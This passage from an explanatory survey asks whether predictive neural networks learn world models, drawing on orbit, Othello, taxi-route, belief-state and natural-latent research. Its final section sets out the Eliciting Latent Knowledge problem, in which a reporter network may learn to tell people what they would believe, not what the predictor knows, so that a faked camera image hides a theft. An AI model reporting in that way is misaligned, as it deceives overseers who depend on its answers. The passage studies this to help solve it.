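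The rebuttal doesn't apply to the two networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7 per cent of intersections from one network and 17.1 per cent from the other. These networks produced excellent routes even though their internal maps were poor. A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so their training data had no examples of recovering from one.

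Changing the training objective can also improve the map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025) train a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next symbol. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller random-walk networks, and could decode 94.8 per cent of street connections from the one trained this way, compared with 81.9 per cent from the other. Success on detours was only slightly higher, at 78.5 per cent compared with 77.5 per cent.

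Chess networks have a similar weakness. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses an adversary that chooses legal sequences of moves to make a network break the rules, and it often succeeds against networks trained in many ways. An adversary can seek out the rare contexts where errors add little to log loss.

### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law that explains them.

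Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in new systems. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on small sets of examples for new tasks. The answers in these tasks depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine the motion in Newton's theory. If the network had organised its knowledge around these quantities, it should have generalised in similar ways to situations where their values were similar. It often failed to do so, and it also often treated situations alike when the values differed.

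In a more direct test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. For a control model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

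Part of the failure may come from choosing force as the target. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. Someone could therefore predict its positions almost perfectly without knowing the force. This can't explain the whole result, because orbits do show how the sun's pull weakens with distance, and three of the five formulas didn't include distance.

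Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the network's design. The original divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours, and did so poorly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs so that the network would learn to correct small errors, and varied how many earlier positions it could see. To find out what it had learned, they fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, with 1 indicating a perfect fit.

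| Positions the network can see | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given 100 positions in effect fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it, as Kepler might have done, while one given two positions computed Newtonian forces. The first network predicted better because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise, so in this experiment training for accurate prediction favoured Kepler's account. Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient. They speculate that only the Newtonian network would cope with situations very unlike its training data.

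The evidence for a Newtonian network is weaker than the fit of 0.999 suggests. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

2 · (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration · Δt².

A network that sees only two positions has to compute the last term to predict the third position, and in these simulations the acceleration equals the force per unit of mass. The probe may therefore have found little more than the forecast itself. For one planet and a fixed sun, the ellipse and the force law also predict the same orbit. Their predictions would differ if a second star approached, much as the two gearboxes might behave differently if someone threw a switch.

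Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues also reply, in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They instead leave the network unchanged and fit a single linear probe. On orbits and fluids outside the range of the training data, such probes recovered physical quantities with correlations above 0.90, while fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that change with time, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. Fine-tuning can also suggest knowledge that the original network lacked. In a simulated supernova, a fine-tuned network estimated energy accurately although the original network had failed to learn to predict the explosion.

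This weakens the claim that the orbit network contained no physics. But Internò and colleagues fitted their probes to the true values, so they showed that a physicist who knows what to look for can find the physics in the network. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would apply that physics to a new task with little help, and it didn't.

Even if a network contains the right physics, its forecasts may not use it. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found that improving a network's estimates of physical quantities did not automatically improve its long forecasts. In their tests on video, generating the forecast from learned equations of motion helped most. For a simple pendulum, this reduced the typical error in the angle over 400 steps from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

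### Boards and beliefs inside networks

The best-known evidence for world models comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip those they trap. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and others trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then recovered the positions of the discs from its internal activity. When they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

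The first probes that worked well were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a powerful probe might compute the board itself from the list of moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this doubt by showing that a linear probe can read the board from the network if it labels each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, the labels researchers tried first.

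*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the result. The network's predicted move was legal in 99.94 per cent of positions, and the linear probe was right about 99 per cent of squares. Much of the board is easy to guess because discs never move and only change colour, so the paper compared the probe with a board where every disc kept its original colour. The probe closed 92 per cent of the gap between that board's accuracy and a perfect score, so the network must keep track of most flips.

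Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models represented the board in similar ways. These representations could be matched to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their own Othello networks on new tasks and found that the networks made little use of the board. Each task randomly assigned 0 or 1 to every board position, so the answer depended only on the position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same answer to different games that reached the same position, and 0.62 for giving different answers to different positions. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

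The networks tended to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the board, its drawings contained errors but often had the same legal moves as the real board. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues found similar internal patterns for intersections with the same legal turns. That network also had an accurate map, and the grouping helped because confusing two such intersections can still lead to a legal turn.

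These results are compatible if a network can contain a world model without using it for every purpose. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define a world model by its role in the network's computation. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network computes the robot's position on a floor plan from a camera image, then uses that position to choose a movement. They add checks that the floor plan isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task. Othello-GPT appears to use its representation of the board in this way when it predicts moves, but fine-tuning it on a new task won't necessarily draw on the same representation.

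*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) looked for the posterior itself in transformers trained on sequences from sources that move at random between hidden states. The best possible forecaster of such a source keeps a belief state, the posterior over the current hidden state. With three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point, and for one source, Mess3, the points that can occur form a fractal. A linear map of the network's internal activity reproduced this fractal closely, although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol.

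A predictor can therefore contain a posterior that it wasn't trained to represent. This would be unsurprising for the two coins from the first section, because the posterior weight of the 3/4 coin is always 2p − 1/2, where p is the forecast for a 1. For Mess3, the paper argues that the result is not trivial and reports that a closer match to the fractal was associated with lower loss. But belief states include only what matters for future symbols, so they can't show which of two observationally equivalent sources produced the data.

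### What capable agents must contain

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and others, proves a theorem about agents that can reach a wide range of multi-step goals almost as reliably as the best possible agent. The theorem is that someone who observes how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the approximate probability of each outcome of each action.

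Suppose a lever pays with probability 0.3. Before the agent pulls it 100 times, we ask the agent to announce whether it will aim for at most k payments or for more than k. For k = 29, the better choice is "more than 29", which succeeds with probability 0.54. For k = 30, the better choice is "at most 30", which succeeds with probability 0.55. A perfect agent therefore switches at 30, and dividing 30 by 100 gives the lever's probability. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

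The theorem requires the agent to succeed at goals throughout its environment. AIXI accurately predicted what happened when it pulled the same lever forever, but it learned nothing about the room it never entered, and an agent like that fails any goal that involves the room. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and can get from any state to any other, which rules out a door that locks permanently. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random, though the model extracted from a randomised agent is less accurate.

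Such a world model consists of the probabilities of what follows each action. An agent that can turn the gearbox's wheel to any position on request must contain the relation between crank and wheel, but it need not contain the number of gears. For many purposes this is enough. *World Models* (2026), a survey, holds that a world model needs to reproduce only the aspects of the world that are useful for prediction and control. Other researchers require more, so the same network may have a world model by one definition but not by another.

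| Work | What counts as a world model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues (2024) | States and rules that allow exactly the valid sequences | How the network represents the states |
| Vafa and colleagues (2025) | States that guide its answers to new tasks | Whether fine-tuning destroyed what it had learned |
| Li and colleagues | An internal state through which it computes its output | Whether it will use that state for other tasks |
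| Liu and colleagues | The mechanism that generates the data | Whether that mechanism improves its forecasts |
| *General agents contain world models* | The probabilities of what follows each action | Which hidden mechanism produces them |

### Translating between predictors

If two predictors make the same forecasts but explain them with different hidden variables, it may still be possible to translate one set of variables into the other. John Wentworth and David Lorell give conditions that guarantee this in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. For two observable parts of the world, a latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

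- Mediation: for someone who knows the latent, one part gives no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

Suppose we split the tosses of the coin with a 1/4 or 3/4 chance of showing 1 into two parts, the odd-numbered and the even-numbered tosses. Once we know which coin it is, the odd tosses give us no more information about the even ones. We can also identify the coin from the long-run frequency of 1s in either part. The choice of coin is therefore a natural latent.

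Suppose a second forecaster gives all tosses the same probabilities as the first but explains them with a different latent that also meets the mediation condition. Given this latent's value, the odd tosses are independent of the even tosses, so the coin we infer from the odd tosses is independent of the coin we infer from the even tosses. But these are always the same coin, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. The latent's value therefore determines the coin, so we can translate from this latent to the coin.

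Ann's latent specifies whether the source is the 1/4 coin, the 3/4 coin or the even mixture of the two. If it is the even mixture, the odd tosses still give information about the even ones, because both depend on a coin that the latent doesn't specify. Her latent therefore fails the mediation condition, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The redundancy condition excludes variables that the data don't reveal, such as a coin's metal or the number of gears, and another predictor may have nothing that corresponds to them.

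Wentworth and Lorell prove that their conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of this kind. They suggest that people can communicate because many words refer to natural latents. A new scientific theory should also contain counterparts of an old theory's natural latents if the old theory predicted the relevant parts of the world correctly and the new one explains how those parts are connected. They expect predictors with limited capacity to represent natural latents often, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that carries all the information one part gives about another. The similar boards in Yuan and Søgaard's seven models fit this expectation but don't test the theorem.

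### Facts that good forecasts don't reveal

A predictor may contain information that its forecasts don't reveal. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible course of action. If one course of action would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the predictor correctly forecasts an image of a diamond. To make this forecast, it may have inferred that the diamond would be gone, but it would forecast the same image if the diamond were safe.

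This differs from the case of the silver and copper coins. Knowing a coin's metal doesn't help predict its tosses, so a predictor of the tosses probably contains no answer about the metal to extract. But the theft is one of the events that lead to the camera image, and someone could check on the diamond by opening the vault.

An obvious remedy is to train a second network, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal activity. People would supply the right answers for training whenever they could tell. But a reporter could match all of those answers either by translating what the predictor has computed or by predicting what a person would believe after seeing the camera image. These two methods give different answers only when the image would fool people, and people can't supply the right answer in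 those cases, so adding more examples doesn't help.

The result then depends on which reporter the training method favours. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated or slow reporters, and describe a situation in which each could fail. For example, if the predictor's variables are very unlike human concepts, translating them may take a more complicated network than imitating a person does.

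The Othello and taxi-route studies didn't have this problem, because the researchers knew the true board or position in every case and could fit and check their probes against it. They also knew which variables to look for, although in Othello it took a second study to find the right way to label the discs.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem helps with part of the problem. Suppose the vault also has a scale under the diamond. While both instruments work, either one shows whether the diamond is there, and its presence explains why they agree. The diamond's presence is then a natural latent, so any predictor that makes the same forecasts and accounts for the agreement between the instruments must have variables that determine whether the diamond is there. The theorem doesn't give their location in the network. It also no longer applies to the camera once a thief can fake the image, because the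 image alone then doesn't show whether the diamond is there.
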